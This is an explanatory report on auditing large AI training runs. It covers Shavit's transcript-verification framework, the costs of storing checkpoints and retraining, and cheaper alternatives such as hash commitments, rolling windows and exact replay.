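# Auditing AI training runs: what checkpoint storage and retraining cost, and the cheaper alternatives

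## What a retraining audit checks and why it is expensive

Companies that develop large AI models make claims about how they trained them: how much computing a run took, which data went into it, which methods they applied. Outsiders can confirm little of this by looking at a data center, because a run that breaks a rule uses the same hardware as one that keeps it and differs at most in its code and data. A retraining audit checks such claims against the developer's records. The developer hands over an account of the run together with saved intermediate states of the model. The auditor, who may be a regulator, another state or a hired firm, loads one of those states, repeats a stretch of the training and compares the outcome with the next state in the record. (Technical papers call the developer the Prover and the auditor the Verifier.)

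Repeating a whole run costs about as much as the original. Much of the research on these audits is therefore about how to repeat less of the run, or how to learn the same things in other ways.

### Steps, checkpoints and transcripts

A neural network's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Each training step runs a batch of training data through the network (the forward pass) and computes a loss, which measures how far the output is from the desired one. A backward pass then computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. The optimizer, a rule for turning gradients into adjustments, slightly adjusts all the weights, and the next step starts with a new batch. A large run repeats this thousands or millions of times over weeks or months.

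In symbols, with W for the weights, D for a batch and L for the loss:

g_t = ∇L(W_t, D_t)  and  W_{t+1} = W_t + u(g_1, …, g_t)

The update u depends on earlier gradients as well as the latest one, because common optimizers such as Adam keep running averages for every weight, called the optimizer state. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in the run, and resuming training from it exactly also requires the optimizer state. For large models, a single checkpoint can take up terabytes.

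An audit is possible because the current weights, optimizer state, next batches, code and random seed almost completely determine the next state of a training run. A developer can therefore document a run with a training transcript, which Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, writes as T = {M, D, W}. M is the metadata needed to repeat the run (settings, loss function, random seed), D is the training batches in order, and W is a series of checkpoints.

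A developer might declare that a run used a particular dataset and 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications used to measure training compute). A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per weight for every token, or word fragment, of training text, so a model with 100 billion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens would use about 10^25 FLOP. The auditor can do this calculation from the transcript, but by itself it only shows that the developer's figures agree with each other.

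The rerun is what ties them to something that happened. The auditor picks two adjacent checkpoints, W_i and W_{i+k}, which lie k steps apart, loads the first, feeds in the recorded batches in the recorded order and arrives at a checkpoint of its own, W′_{i+k}. The segment passes if

‖W_{i+k} − W′_{i+k}‖ < ε

that is, if the distance between the two lists of weights stays below a small tolerance. If the developer had listed harmless text where the real batches held code for breaking into computers, the gradients would differ and the segment should end somewhere else.

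### Shavit's framework

An auditor who verifies a transcript learns nothing from it about runs the developer left out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND that has not had formal peer review, separates confirming that declared uses of computing were as declared from confirming that no large undeclared uses exist. Shavit's proposal connects the two tasks through the chips.

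During training, each chip in a large cluster holds a shard of the model's weights. Shavit proposes that the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, briefly freeze the chip at random moments and copy the shard to storage that the developer controls. The timing must be random because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in innocent weights just before each copy. The firmware also computes a hash of the shard, a short string that in practice no other input yields. It either keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to or signs the hash and sends it to a server the auditor trusts.

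Inspectors later examine a random sample of the developer's chips, and for every hash they find, the developer must give them a transcript of a training run that reached the hashed weights at some point. A shard has millions or billions of values. Even with each value rounded to a single bit, there are far more than 2^(10^6) possible shards, so a logged shard works as a fingerprint of the training that led to it. A third element, a directory of who owns which chips, prevents a developer from doing the forbidden run on secret hardware.

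Shavit proposes that the auditor do all this without seeing the data or the weights. The developer first submits only hashes of the transcript, and the auditor uses them to choose which segments and data samples to examine. The test then runs on a neutral cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection and no lasting storage. The developer gives the cluster the actual files, and it checks them against the hashes, reruns the chosen segments and compares the relevant slice of the result with the shard the chip logged. It reports a pass or a fail, and a fail leads to an investigation. After a pass, the cluster can compute whatever the rule covers, such as the makeup of the training data or the final model's score on an agreed test.

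Shavit acknowledges gaps in this design. Developers already own hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. Chips used for training also do other work, such as climate modeling, and Shavit has no reliable way to distinguish the two, so some chips would need exemptions. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that the developer lets the auditor monitor.

### Why the auditor cannot just rerun everything

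Shavit gives four reasons, and it matters that they call for different remedies.

One obstacle is secrecy, because developers will not show an auditor their data, weights and settings. Running the audit on a neutral cluster solves this, if the two sides can agree on one.

Rerunning every transcript is also expensive, because it takes as much compute as all the original runs together. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, preprint, June 2026) cites about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,384 chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with published cost estimates of $60 million to $120 million. An auditor responsible for several developers would need a computing budget as large as theirs combined. The obvious way to reduce the cost is to check only some segments.

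The third obstacle is hardware noise. It makes two runs of the same updates on the same data slowly diverge, so even an honest full rerun would probably not match the declared final weights. This is why the test has a tolerance, and it is another reason to use short segments, which diverge less.

More computing does not help with the last reason, which is that a developer may be able to construct a false transcript that reproduces the logged weights. In Shavit's trivial example, the developer claims that the snapshot was the random starting point and that no training had happened yet. Baker and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which the developer submits "training" code that overwrites the weights with precomputed values hidden in the data. An auditor who reran all of it would find a perfect match. Baker and colleagues therefore require a declaration to be both faithful and unique.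 It is faithful if running it gives the claimed result, and unique if nobody could feasibly have produced it except by doing the declared work. Rerunning tests only faithfulness, so uniqueness needs further constraints on what counts as an acceptable transcript.

### The problem of the true transcript

Shavit calls the protocol that the auditor needs a proof-of-training-transcript. It consists of rules that the developer follows while training and reporting, and a test that the auditor runs. The test must finish within time J and accept a true transcript with probability above 1 − δ₁, where δ₁ is small. No procedure that takes less than time F may turn the true transcript into a substantially different one that passes with probability above 1 − δ₂, so a forger who takes less than F is caught with probability at least δ₂. "Substantially different" means a minimum number of inserted or deleted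 data points, or a minimum gap in the settings. A useful protocol has a small J and a very large F.

The idea comes from proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 for settling who owns a model. They assumed the forger was a thief who had the final weights and the training data but did not know the order of the data. When an auditor is checking compliance with training rules, the forger is the developer, who did the real training, holds the real transcript, and might be willing to use twice the original compute to hide a forbidden run. Shavit thinks this problem is strictly harder than proof-of-learning, and other researchers had already found attacks that defeat the original proof-of-learning test. Baker and colleagues are a little more hopeful, because if the auditor can separately account for what all the developer's chips were doing, the developer has no large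 hidden supply of compute for the forgery, and the problem becomes closer to proof-of-learning.

The auditor has some advantages too. The developer must commit to a transcript before learning which tests the auditor will run, so the auditor can keep a set of secret tests, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does not disclose all its methods. The rules can also require every run to start from weights that a known random generator produces from a short seed. This stops a developer from presenting one long run as several short ones, each starting from the final weights of the one before.

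The developer can also log a hash of the settings and the ordered data before training begins, when it cannot yet know which weights the chips will record. This measure works poorly for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data during training, because the developer cannot hash data that does not exist yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list reinforcement learning among the methods that frontier models increasingly depend on, so this gap has probably grown since 2023.

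Shavit left secure and efficient protocols to future work. Two years later, Baker and colleagues still described the available defenses as heuristic, with only limited experimental support.

### Why a partial check can be enough

All of this assumes that the developer is what Shavit calls a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography for a party that would gain by breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. An audit can deter such a developer by making the risk of exposure high enough, even if it is not certain to catch every violation.

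Suppose a developer gains G from a violation that stays hidden, loses L if caught, and has a probability p of being caught. The violation benefits the developer on average only if (1 − p)G exceeds pL, so the developer has reason to comply once p is greater than G/(G + L). If L is nine times G, any chance of detection above 10% gives the developer reason to comply.

With mild penalties the required chance climbs quickly. Under the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, fines for developers of general-purpose models stop at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as the European Commission (2025) sets out in its guidelines for these developers. If a violation were worth 10% of turnover, a 3% fine alone would deter only when the chance of detection was above 77%. (The Commission can also have a model recalled from the market, which could hurt much more.)

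The assumption looks weakest where a developer, or the state behind it, has decided the model is worth getting caught for. Shavit's basic scheme finds a run within a set period after it ends (a month in his worked examples), and he concedes that copies of a finished model's weights can spread undetectably. To catch a run before it is complete, an auditor has to set the threshold lower and sample during training. The scheme also can't force anyone to take part. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do.

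### The three running costs

Apart from the initial expense of trusted clusters and modified chips, Shavit counts three costs that continue for as long as the system operates.

Writing a checkpoint or logging a shard interrupts training and wastes the time of every chip that has to wait. In a synchronized run, the whole cluster may have to wait for one chip.

Storage is the next cost, since the developer must keep its transcripts, with all their checkpoints, until the auditor has inspected them. The developer needs a transcript for every run that used a sampled chip, including small experiments, because an inspector who finds a hash on a chip cannot tell which kind of run it came from until the developer produces the matching transcript.

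The third cost is the computing that the auditor's tests use up on the trusted cluster.

Shavit expects all three to grow in proportion to the developer's total compute. If he is right, the overhead would be the same percentage for large developers as for small ones. He thinks developers would accept an overhead of 1% of their compute spending much more easily than one of 20%. On a $100 million run, those overheads would be $1 million and $20 million. Governments could insist on the higher figure, but he notes that in arms control, the most stringent verification demands may have made states less likely to comply. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues similarly aim to add no more than a single-digit percentage to the cost of training.

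If the auditor's cluster is as efficient as the developer's, a budget of 1% pays for rerunning at most one segment in a hundred, and less than that once the pauses and the disks are paid for. Shavit suggests looking for cheaper, cruder tests that establish only limited facts about a run, and saving retraining for cases where those tests give grounds for suspicion.

### Who would need such an audit in 2026

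The AI Act comes closest to creating a legal need for such audits. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have capabilities that pose "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. A developer near that threshold has a motive to underreport its compute, and the Commission has had the power to investigate and fine developers since 2 August 2026.

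Developers, however, estimate their training compute themselves. The European Commission lets them use any method, whether based on chip usage or the model's architecture, provided that in their "best judgement" the estimate is accurate to within 30%. They must document their method and assumptions. With that margin, a developer could report 8 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure is 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. A retraining audit would be far more exact than the rule requires.

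A retraining audit would also measure something slightly different from the legal total, which includes the computing used to generate non-public synthetic training data, even samples that are later discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count toward the legal total, but a transcript of weight updates lists only the 10. To confirm the legal total, an auditor would also need records of the data generation.

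The Commission can go beyond the reported number. Under *Article 92* in the European Commission's text of the Act, it may evaluate a model itself if the developer has supplied insufficient information, or to investigate systemic risks, and may request access that extends to source code. Under Article 2 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), such access may include programming interfaces, source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and potentially everything the developer's employees can reach. The article does not mention transcripts, intermediate checkpoints or reruns. The wording about employees might cover old checkpoints if a developer still has them, but the article does not require developers to keep them.

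*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), produced for the EU, discusses methods for checking declared compute without repeating any training. These include comparing different ways of measuring the same run, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters.

The US federal executive order that used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP also relied on developers' own reports, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, and was revoked in 2025. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it gives no outsider a right to demand a transcript. State laws add their own reporting duties, but whether any could cover training records depends on the individual statute.

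The remaining case is agreements between states, for which Shavit and Baker and colleagues mainly designed their schemes. A government that limits its own AI development needs some assurance that its rivals are doing the same, and it has little reason to take their word for it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, written by independent scientists, observes that existing rules in the EU, the US and China include self-reporting by developers, and holds that this does not replace outside verification. States have accepted intrusive checks before when both sides benefited. Under the START treaties, for example, Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a working method for verifying AI training has to exist before negotiations begin, because without one, states cannot choose a verifiable agreement.

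## How much storage training checkpoints need

The disk space an audit requires depends on how large each checkpoint is, how many the developer keeps and how long they must stay on disk. Checkpoint size depends almost entirely on the number formats the developer trains in.

### The size of one checkpoint

Most large models train in mixed precision. The chips do most of the arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, often in a format called BF16, which take up two bytes each. A single update is often too small to register in 16 bits, so the optimizer also keeps a master copy of every weight in 32 bits, or four bytes. Adam's two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square, take another four bytes each. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, a paper on a system for saving checkpoints, add this up for a model with N weights:

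2N (16-bit weights) + 4N (master copy) + 8N (two averages) = 14N bytes

Storing the 16-bit weights is redundant in principle, because rounding the master copy reproduces them. *FFTrainer* (2025) describes a system for quick recovery from failures that removes duplicates before saving and uses 12 bytes per weight for Adam. A full state therefore takes 12 to 14 bytes per weight, compared with two for the 16-bit weights alone.

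For Llama 3.1 405B, the weights take up 810 GB and the full state takes up 4.9 to 5.7 TB. For a model with one trillion weights, the weights take up 2 TB and the full state 12 to 14 TB.

The smaller figure is too low for an auditor who wants to retrain from a checkpoint, because the rerun needs the optimizer state, which makes up most of a checkpoint according to *DataStates-LLM* (2026). Comparing results at the end of a segment takes only the weights. But in a continuous record each checkpoint ends one segment and starts the next, so the developer has to keep the full state every time.

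A checkpoint also holds some small items that matter more than their size suggests. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the checkpointing system at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, lists the state of the random number generator, the step number, the learning-rate schedule and the data loader's position in the training data. The data loader's state took up about 1 GB in one of the paper's text configurations, and its buffer can reach 20 GB when a model is trained to generate video. Without these items, the rerun could train on the wrong batches.

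Mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. A checkpoint stores the weights and optimizer states of every expert, so its size grows with the total number of weights, not the number active per token. Kimi K2 has roughly one trillion weights, with about 32 billion active per token, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. Its checkpoint would need 12 to 14 TB under the usual number formats.

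Optimizers that keep their averages in lower precision need fewer bytes per weight. Without the redundant copy, the state takes 8 bytes per weight with both averages in 16 bits, or about 6 with both in 8 bits, plus a little for scaling factors. For the trillion-weight model, that is 8 TB or about 6 TB. If the developer didn't train that way, rounding the 32-bit state afterwards also saves space, but it is a form of compression and changes the point from which the auditor's rerun starts.

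### A whole run

The number of checkpoints depends on the number of training steps. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the model, states that the 405B run began with batches of 4 million tokens, soon moved to 8 million, and went to 16 million after 2.87 trillion tokens. *Llama 3.1*, a short technical summary, gives the total training data as 15.6 trillion tokens. These figures imply about 360,000 steps before the last change in batch size and 795,000 after it. The total of about 1.15 million is consistent with the 1.2-million-step learning-rate schedule in Meta's report. The table rounds this down to one million steps and uses 14 bytes per weight for the full state. Its last column assumes an illustrative storage price of $20 per terabyte per month.

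| What the developer keeps | Copies | Total | Cost of one year's storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only, every step | 1,000,000 | 810 PB | $194 million |
| Full state, every 100 steps | 10,000 | 57 PB | $13.6 million |
| Full state, every 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 5.7 PB | $1.4 million |
| Full state, every 10,000 steps | 100 | 0.57 PB | $0.14 million |

(A petabyte, PB, is 1,000 terabytes.)

The storage system for Meta's training cluster held 240 PB across 7,500 servers. Saving the weights at every step would fill it after about 300,000 steps, roughly a quarter of the way through the run, even if it held nothing else. Saving the full training state every 1,000 steps would take up 2.4% of it.

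On a $100 million run, which is within the range of estimates for the 405B model, storing the weights from every step for a year would cost nearly twice as much as the training, while storing full states at 1,000-step intervals for a year would add about 1.4%. These figures assume a price of $240 per terabyte per year, and a second copy for safety would double them. The assumed price is consistent with the one cost estimate that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give, which is that 81 TB, enough for a rolling window of 100 weight snapshots, would cost less than 0.1% of a $100 million budget, or less than about $1,200 per terabyte. At $1,200 per terabyte, the 1,000-step record would take 7% of the budget.

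The rest of the transcript adds little to the total. Meta's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so a simple encoding takes four bytes per token. The entire training text would then take up about 62 TB, roughly the size of eleven full checkpoints.

The shards that Shavit's firmware copies from the chips also need storage. Meta divided the model's weights among groups of 128 GPUs (the chips that do the training), so each GPU holds about 6.3 GB of weights. In his worked examples, Shavit assumes one snapshot per chip every ten days. On 16,384 GPUs that would produce about 10 TB a day, or around 0.7 PB over the 67 days the run would take at Meta's reported speed without interruptions. This would add only about 12% to the 5.7 PB.

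### What developers already save

Developers already save checkpoints without being audited, because large clusters often fail. During 54 days of training the 405B model, Meta counted 466 interruptions, or one every 2.8 hours, and a single failed GPU could force the whole job to restart from the last checkpoint. Audit costs should therefore include only what goes beyond normal practice.

Developers commonly save a checkpoint every 30 minutes or every 100 training steps, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Both intervals are shorter than the 1,000 steps in the table, which take a little over an hour and a half at Meta's reported speed late in the run. An audit that used a checkpoint every 1,000 steps would therefore only require the developer to keep some of the checkpoints it already saves.

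Saving checkpoints now also takes little time away from training. Wan, Han and colleagues measured this on a 405-billion-weight model running on 8,960 GPUs. Training stopped for 0.59 seconds while the GPUs handed over their state, and the transfer to permanent storage continued in the background. The whole save took 51 seconds. With one save every ten minutes, the stoppages would take up about 0.1% of training time. Their company's older system took an average of 200 seconds to save a model less than half that size, although some of that time could also overlap with training.

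Saving after every step can slow training much more than saving occasionally. Wan, Liu and colleagues tested it on models with 70 billion and 256 billion weights, using up to 16,384 GPUs. When training had to wait for each standard save to finish, throughput dropped to around 40% of normal. Their method copied the data while other work was running, and reduced throughput by less than 0.9%. But it is designed to let a crashed job resume, so it saves to the memory and local disks of the training machines and to nearby backup machines. We can't assume an archive that keeps every step would slow training as little.

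Much of the recent engineering has the same limitation for auditors, who may arrive months later and can then use only the full saves. Han and colleagues frequently save small incremental updates in memory and send full states to remote storage less often. Once a full state is stored remotely, their system deletes the older copies in memory. They tested it on 16 GPUs with models of up to 40 billion weights, far smaller than the largest runs. FFTrainer likewise relies on quick copies to recover from most failures and makes a full save only after a longer interval, for example 500 steps.

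The time lost to saving checkpoints depends considerably on the software. *GoCkpt* (2025), a method that spreads each save over several training steps, improved throughput by 38.4% over conventional background saving in the paper's tests, but by only 4.8% over the best existing method. A developer with an outdated system could lose far more time to each additional checkpoint than ByteDance does.

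For an audit, the developer habit that matters most is how long they keep checkpoints. Wan, Han and colleagues report that ByteDance requires all checkpoint files to be preserved "for traceability". New files sit on fast solid-state drives, where evaluation jobs fetch them soon after they appear. The system later moves them to cheaper hard disks, since few people need them again unless something goes wrong in training. The whole storage system holds hundreds of petabytes. If a company with this policy saved a Llama-sized run every 100 steps, it would already have 57 PB of full states, ten times the 5.7 PB in the table for saving every 1,000 steps. An audit would then add almost nothing to its storage for the main run. A developer that deletes all but its latest few checkpoints would have to pay for the entire 5.7 PB. ByteDance's policy is weak evidence about what other companies do.

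### How long the files must stay

The files have to be kept until the auditor inspects them, so storage costs rise the longer the inspection takes to happen. In the later part of the 405B run, a step of 16 million tokens would take about six seconds at Meta's reported speed. Saving the full state every 1,000 steps would therefore produce about 83 TB a day. A cluster training continuously at that rate would have to hold 2.5 PB if the auditor cleared the files for deletion after 30 days, 30 PB if it took a year, and 150 PB under a five-year retention rule.

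These quantities apply if the auditor can clear a run's files piece by piece. If the auditor waits until the run is over to choose what to check, the developer has to keep every file from the first day on, plus any that accumulate during the inspection.

### Post-training

Pre-training on large amounts of text accounts for most of the steps, but developers train the model further before releasing it. Meta put the 405B model through six rounds of post-training, each with fine-tuning on example answers followed by training on human preferences. The fine-tuning took 8,500 to 9,000 steps in each round. Saving the full state every 1,000 steps would add around 54 checkpoints over the six rounds, or 0.3 PB, and the preference training would add some more.

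The record also has to include side branches. Meta averaged several checkpoints from the end of pre-training to produce the final pre-trained model, and later averaged models from experiments with different data or settings. No training segment ends in these averaged weights, so the auditor needs every checkpoint that went into the average, and a transcript for each, to confirm them.

Meta's numbers are a poor guide to runs that rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on answers it has just generated. The transcript has to contain those answers and scores, because they are the training data. A trillion generated tokens would fit in 4 TB, which is less than one full state of the 405B model. A second network can add more than the text does. PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually trains one, called the critic, to predict how well an answer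 will score. A critic as large as the main model doubles the size of every checkpoint.

### Small runs

Experiments add the multiplier that is hardest to estimate. Shavit's rule covers every run on a sampled chip, and the developer doesn't know in advance which chips the inspectors will pick, so in practice it has to keep transcripts for every run.

Wan, Liu and colleagues counted 778,135 language-model training jobs on ByteDance's platform in three months. Suppose, for illustration, that each job trained a model with one billion weights and kept one full 14 GB state. The total would be 11 PB per quarter, twice the 1,000-step record of a 405B run. With ten checkpoints per job, it would be 109 PB. The true figure could be lower, since some jobs may have been restarts of the same run, or higher, since many jobs are not small. In an earlier six-month count at the company, jobs in its main framework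 for language models used an average of 301 GPUs, while those in a framework often used for routine tests averaged six.

This bears on Shavit's expectation that overhead will be a constant share of compute for large and small developers alike. Suppose that a developer trains N weights on D tokens and saves a full state every q tokens. It stores 14N × D/q bytes and spends about 6ND FLOP, so that

storage per FLOP = 14/(6q)

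Both N and D cancel out, so storage grows in step with compute, as Shavit expects, as long as everyone saves at the same token interval. The formula fails for runs shorter than q tokens, which still produce at least one checkpoint and so need more storage per FLOP. It also fails for mixture-of-experts models, because their storage depends on all the weights, while their compute depends mainly on the active ones. Kimi K2 has about 31 times as many total weights as active ones, so it needs about 31 times as much storage per FLOP as a dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) saved at the same interval.

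Developers may not need to store intermediate states for the shortest runs. If the starting weights come from a known random seed and repeating the whole run takes little compute, the auditor can rerun it from the seed. Shavit also suggests looking for other ways to prove that a chip took part only in a short run, but leaves them to future research.

### Which cost matters most

Write bandwidth is unlikely to be the obstacle. Meta's storage system could sustain 2 TB per second, so writing a full state of the 405B model takes about three seconds, once every hour and a half. Even writing 810 GB of weights at every six-second step would use only about 7% of the sustained rate, while writing full states at every step would use almost half. Meta describes checkpoint writes as bursts that briefly saturate the system, but keeping a checkpoint every 1,000 steps adds no bursts to a schedule that already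 saves more often.

Moving files to the auditor is also manageable, provided the auditor first chooses which segments to check and the developer sends only the files for those. An audit of ten segments out of 1,000 needs ten full starting states and the weights at ten end points, about 65 TB in all. A link of 10 gigabits per second carries that in roughly 14 hours, but would take more than seven weeks to carry the entire 5.7 PB. If the neutral cluster has no outside connection, someone can bring the disks. The auditor's cluster will probably have fewer GPUs than the developer's, so it must split each checkpoint differently when loading it. This is a routine operation. Wan, Han and colleagues recorded 19,844 such conversions in six months just for evaluating models. However, splitting the work differently can affect how exactly the rerun matches the original.

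That leaves capacity multiplied by time. At the assumed price, storing 5.7 PB costs about $113,000 a month. If the developer would otherwise have deleted those files, keeping them would use up an audit budget of $1 million (1% of a $100 million run) in just under nine months, with no money left for retraining segments.

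## Keeping fewer checkpoints without losing the ability to audit

An auditor who reruns ten of 1,000 segments will open at most twenty checkpoints, so the developer pays mostly to store files that nobody reads. The developer can't keep only those twenty, because it must not know in advance which ones the auditor will pick. It can save space in other ways, but most make some check slower, less exact or impossible.

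### Fixing a checkpoint with a hash

A developer commits to a checkpoint by publishing the file's hash immediately after saving it. SHA-256 reduces a file of any size to a 32-byte hash, and the developer can't later substitute a different checkpoint without changing that hash. For 1,000 checkpoints of the 405B model, the auditor would hold 32 KB of hashes instead of 5.7 PB of files.

An auditor needs the complete file to check a plain hash, but a Merkle tree lets the auditor check part of it. The developer cuts the checkpoint into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. To prove a block's contents later, the developer hands over the block and the neighboring hash at each level of the tree. The auditor combines these level by level and accepts the block if the result equals the published root. A 5.7 TB checkpoint in blocks of 1 MB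 gives a tree with 23 levels, so the neighboring hashes for one block total 736 bytes. An auditor can therefore compare one GPU's 6.3 GB of weights with the record without the rest of the checkpoint.

Hashes can also protect the order of the record. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system for checking fine-tuning that a client has bought from an untrusted provider. The provider links the hashed records of all steps into a chain, so it can't insert or remove a step without changing the hashes that follow. It seals the chain after the last step, before a random draw determines which steps the auditor examines. In *SciCheck*, a framework for verifying scientific training runs, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) note that hashes alone can confirm that each segment starts from the weights where the previous one ended.

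A developer could commit to the full training state at every step, even though it could never store all of those states, because hashing is fast. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the speed of a hashing program at 80 to 120 GB per second on an H100, the GPU that Meta used. If the full state of the 405B model is spread evenly over 16,384 GPUs, each GPU holds about 350 MB and can hash it in three to four milliseconds, while a training step takes about six seconds.

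But nobody can recover a file from its hash, so the developer still has to keep, or be able to recreate, everything it may have to produce. As Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out, a published chain of hashes doesn't show that the developer still has the data. If the developer can't produce a sampled state, their protocol counts this as a failure and doesn't allow a new draw. Otherwise a cheating developer could discard incriminating files and get a new draw whenever one was sampled. A valid hash doesn't show that any training took place either, since a developer can also hash invented weights.

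### A rolling window

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the developer keep the weights from the last 100 steps, deleting the oldest weights whenever it saves new ones. For the 405B model, this takes 81 TB, about a seventieth of the 1,000-step record.

At six seconds per step, the window covers the last ten minutes of training, or less than two minutes at the proposal's assumed speed of about one second per step. The auditor has to ask about a step within that time. The developer then has to copy the relevant files out of the window, because a complete proof for one step would take an estimated seven hours on 1,024 GPUs. This works for an auditor who follows the run as it happens, but not for one who gets a tip from a whistleblower a month later.

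A rolling window also conflicts with the proposal's main protocol, in which the developer commits to the whole run before learning which steps the auditor has sampled. By then, the developer would have deleted the data for most of those steps. The paper therefore outlines a variant that repeats the procedure for every window. Before a window begins, the auditor commits to a secret random seed. The developer trains and publishes its hashes, which fixes the record. The auditor then reveals the seed, which determines the sampled steps, and the developer must respond to the checks on those steps before deleting any data the responses depend on. The detection probabilities calculated for the main protocol do not apply to this variant. Nguyen and colleagues apply a similar principle to small models, committing one epoch (a full pass through the training data) at a time, which takes 5 to 17 times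 less storage than keeping every checkpoint.

The 81 TB covers only the 16-bit weights. These are enough for a challenge about the forward pass, but the protocol also checks that the declared optimizer produces each step's new weights from the old ones. With Adam, this check requires the two running averages and the 32-bit master copy of the weights. The paper's formal definition includes the optimizer state in each step's commitment, but its worked example uses plain gradient descent, which has no running averages to store.

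Keeping 100 full states takes 567 TB at 14 bytes per weight, or 486 TB without the redundant 16-bit copy. At the storage price assumed earlier, storing 567 TB would cost about $136,000 a year, up from about $19,000 but still under 0.2% of a $100 million run. Bandwidth is the bigger obstacle, because writing a full state at every one-second step would need nearly three times the bandwidth Meta's storage system can sustain. A developer can avoid writing every state by keeping one full state from the start of each window and recomputing the later ones on request.

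### What weights alone leave out

A developer might prefer to save only 16-bit weights at every checkpoint, which take a seventh of the space of full states. The auditor can still load such a checkpoint, measure its loss on the declared data and compute the gradient for the next batch. But the auditor can't compute the next checkpoint, because a rerun that starts with Adam's running averages set to zero diverges from the original run at the first step.

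The auditor could approximately rebuild the optimizer's averages from the weights at many consecutive steps by recomputing all the gradients. Many language-model runs shrink the old average of the squared gradient by 5% at each step, so after 100 steps the unknown starting value's share of the average is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. With Adam's usual default of 0.1% per step, its share is still about 90%.

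Much of what a single step does is also missing from the 16-bit weights. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), the smallest relative change in BF16 is around 0.8%, and most updates are far smaller, so they appear in the 16-bit weights only after the master copy has accumulated many of them. In that paper's reinforcement-learning run on a 1.5-billion-weight model, more than 99.4% of the 16-bit weights stayed the same from one step to the next. Many different updates would therefore look identical to an auditor with only the 16-bit copies.

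Many weights can appear unchanged even over longer stretches of training. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) compares released checkpoints of models with 7 to 8 billion weights from before and after reinforcement learning or preference training. Between 26% and 79% of the weights showed no change at 16-bit precision. Pre-training usually takes larger steps, so fewer weights should appear unchanged there.

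The same rounding makes reinforcement-learning snapshots cheap to store. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes how to update the GPUs that generate a model's answers by sending them only the weights that changed on the GPUs that train it. This takes about 100 times less data and loses nothing at 16-bit precision. If storage shrank by as much, the weights from 10,000 reinforcement-learning steps on a 405B model would fit in about 81 TB instead of 8.1 PB. An auditor could then examine the model as it was at any step, but still couldn't recompute the step.

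### Sparse checkpoints and exact replay

The developer can save the full training state only occasionally and recompute the states in between when the auditor asks for them. The auditor can still run all the same checks, provided the recomputation gives exactly the same bits. The auditor doesn't have to trust whoever recomputed a state, because its hash must match the one the developer published during training, and even a one-bit difference would make that comparison fail.

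If the developer saves a checkpoint every g steps, then to check step i in Xia and colleagues' system the auditor loads the checkpoint from step

κ(i) = g⌊(i − 1)/g⌋

and runs i − κ(i) steps. With g = 1,000, checking step 2,345 means starting from step 2,000 and running 345 steps. On average it takes about g/2.

A late step of the 405B run, with 16 million tokens, needs about 3.9 × 10^19 FLOP, which is roughly $100 worth of a $100 million run. Wider spacing therefore trades storage for computing:

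| Checkpoint interval | Storage for one year | Regenerating an average missing state | Rerunning a whole segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | $13.6 million | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| 1,000 steps | $1.4 million | $51,000 | $102,000 |
| 10,000 steps | $0.14 million | $510,000 | $1.02 million |

Saving a checkpoint every 10,000 steps instead of every 1,000 cuts storage costs by about $1.2 million a year, but the extra computing needed to recreate three missing states uses up that saving. With checkpoints 10,000 steps apart, rerunning one segment costs as much as the entire 1% audit budget.

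An exact replay needs more than the full state that a developer saves to recover from crashes. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues and Xia and colleagues, the developer also has to record:

- the exact order of the training data
- the seeds behind every random choice
- the number formats and rounding rules
- the version of each kernel (a GPU program for an operation such as matrix multiplication) and the order in which it adds numbers
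- the division of work among the GPUs, and the order in which they combine their results

The order of addition matters because computers round after every addition, so a different order can change the last bits of the sum.

These additional records are small. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) uses replay to remove training examples from a finished model. It logs 32 bytes for each microbatch, the part of a batch that a GPU processes at once. Each entry holds the seed, learning rate, step number and some consistency checks, and a separate file lists the examples in order. Even at one entry per 8,192 tokens, the log for Meta's 15.6 trillion tokens would take up only about 61 GB.

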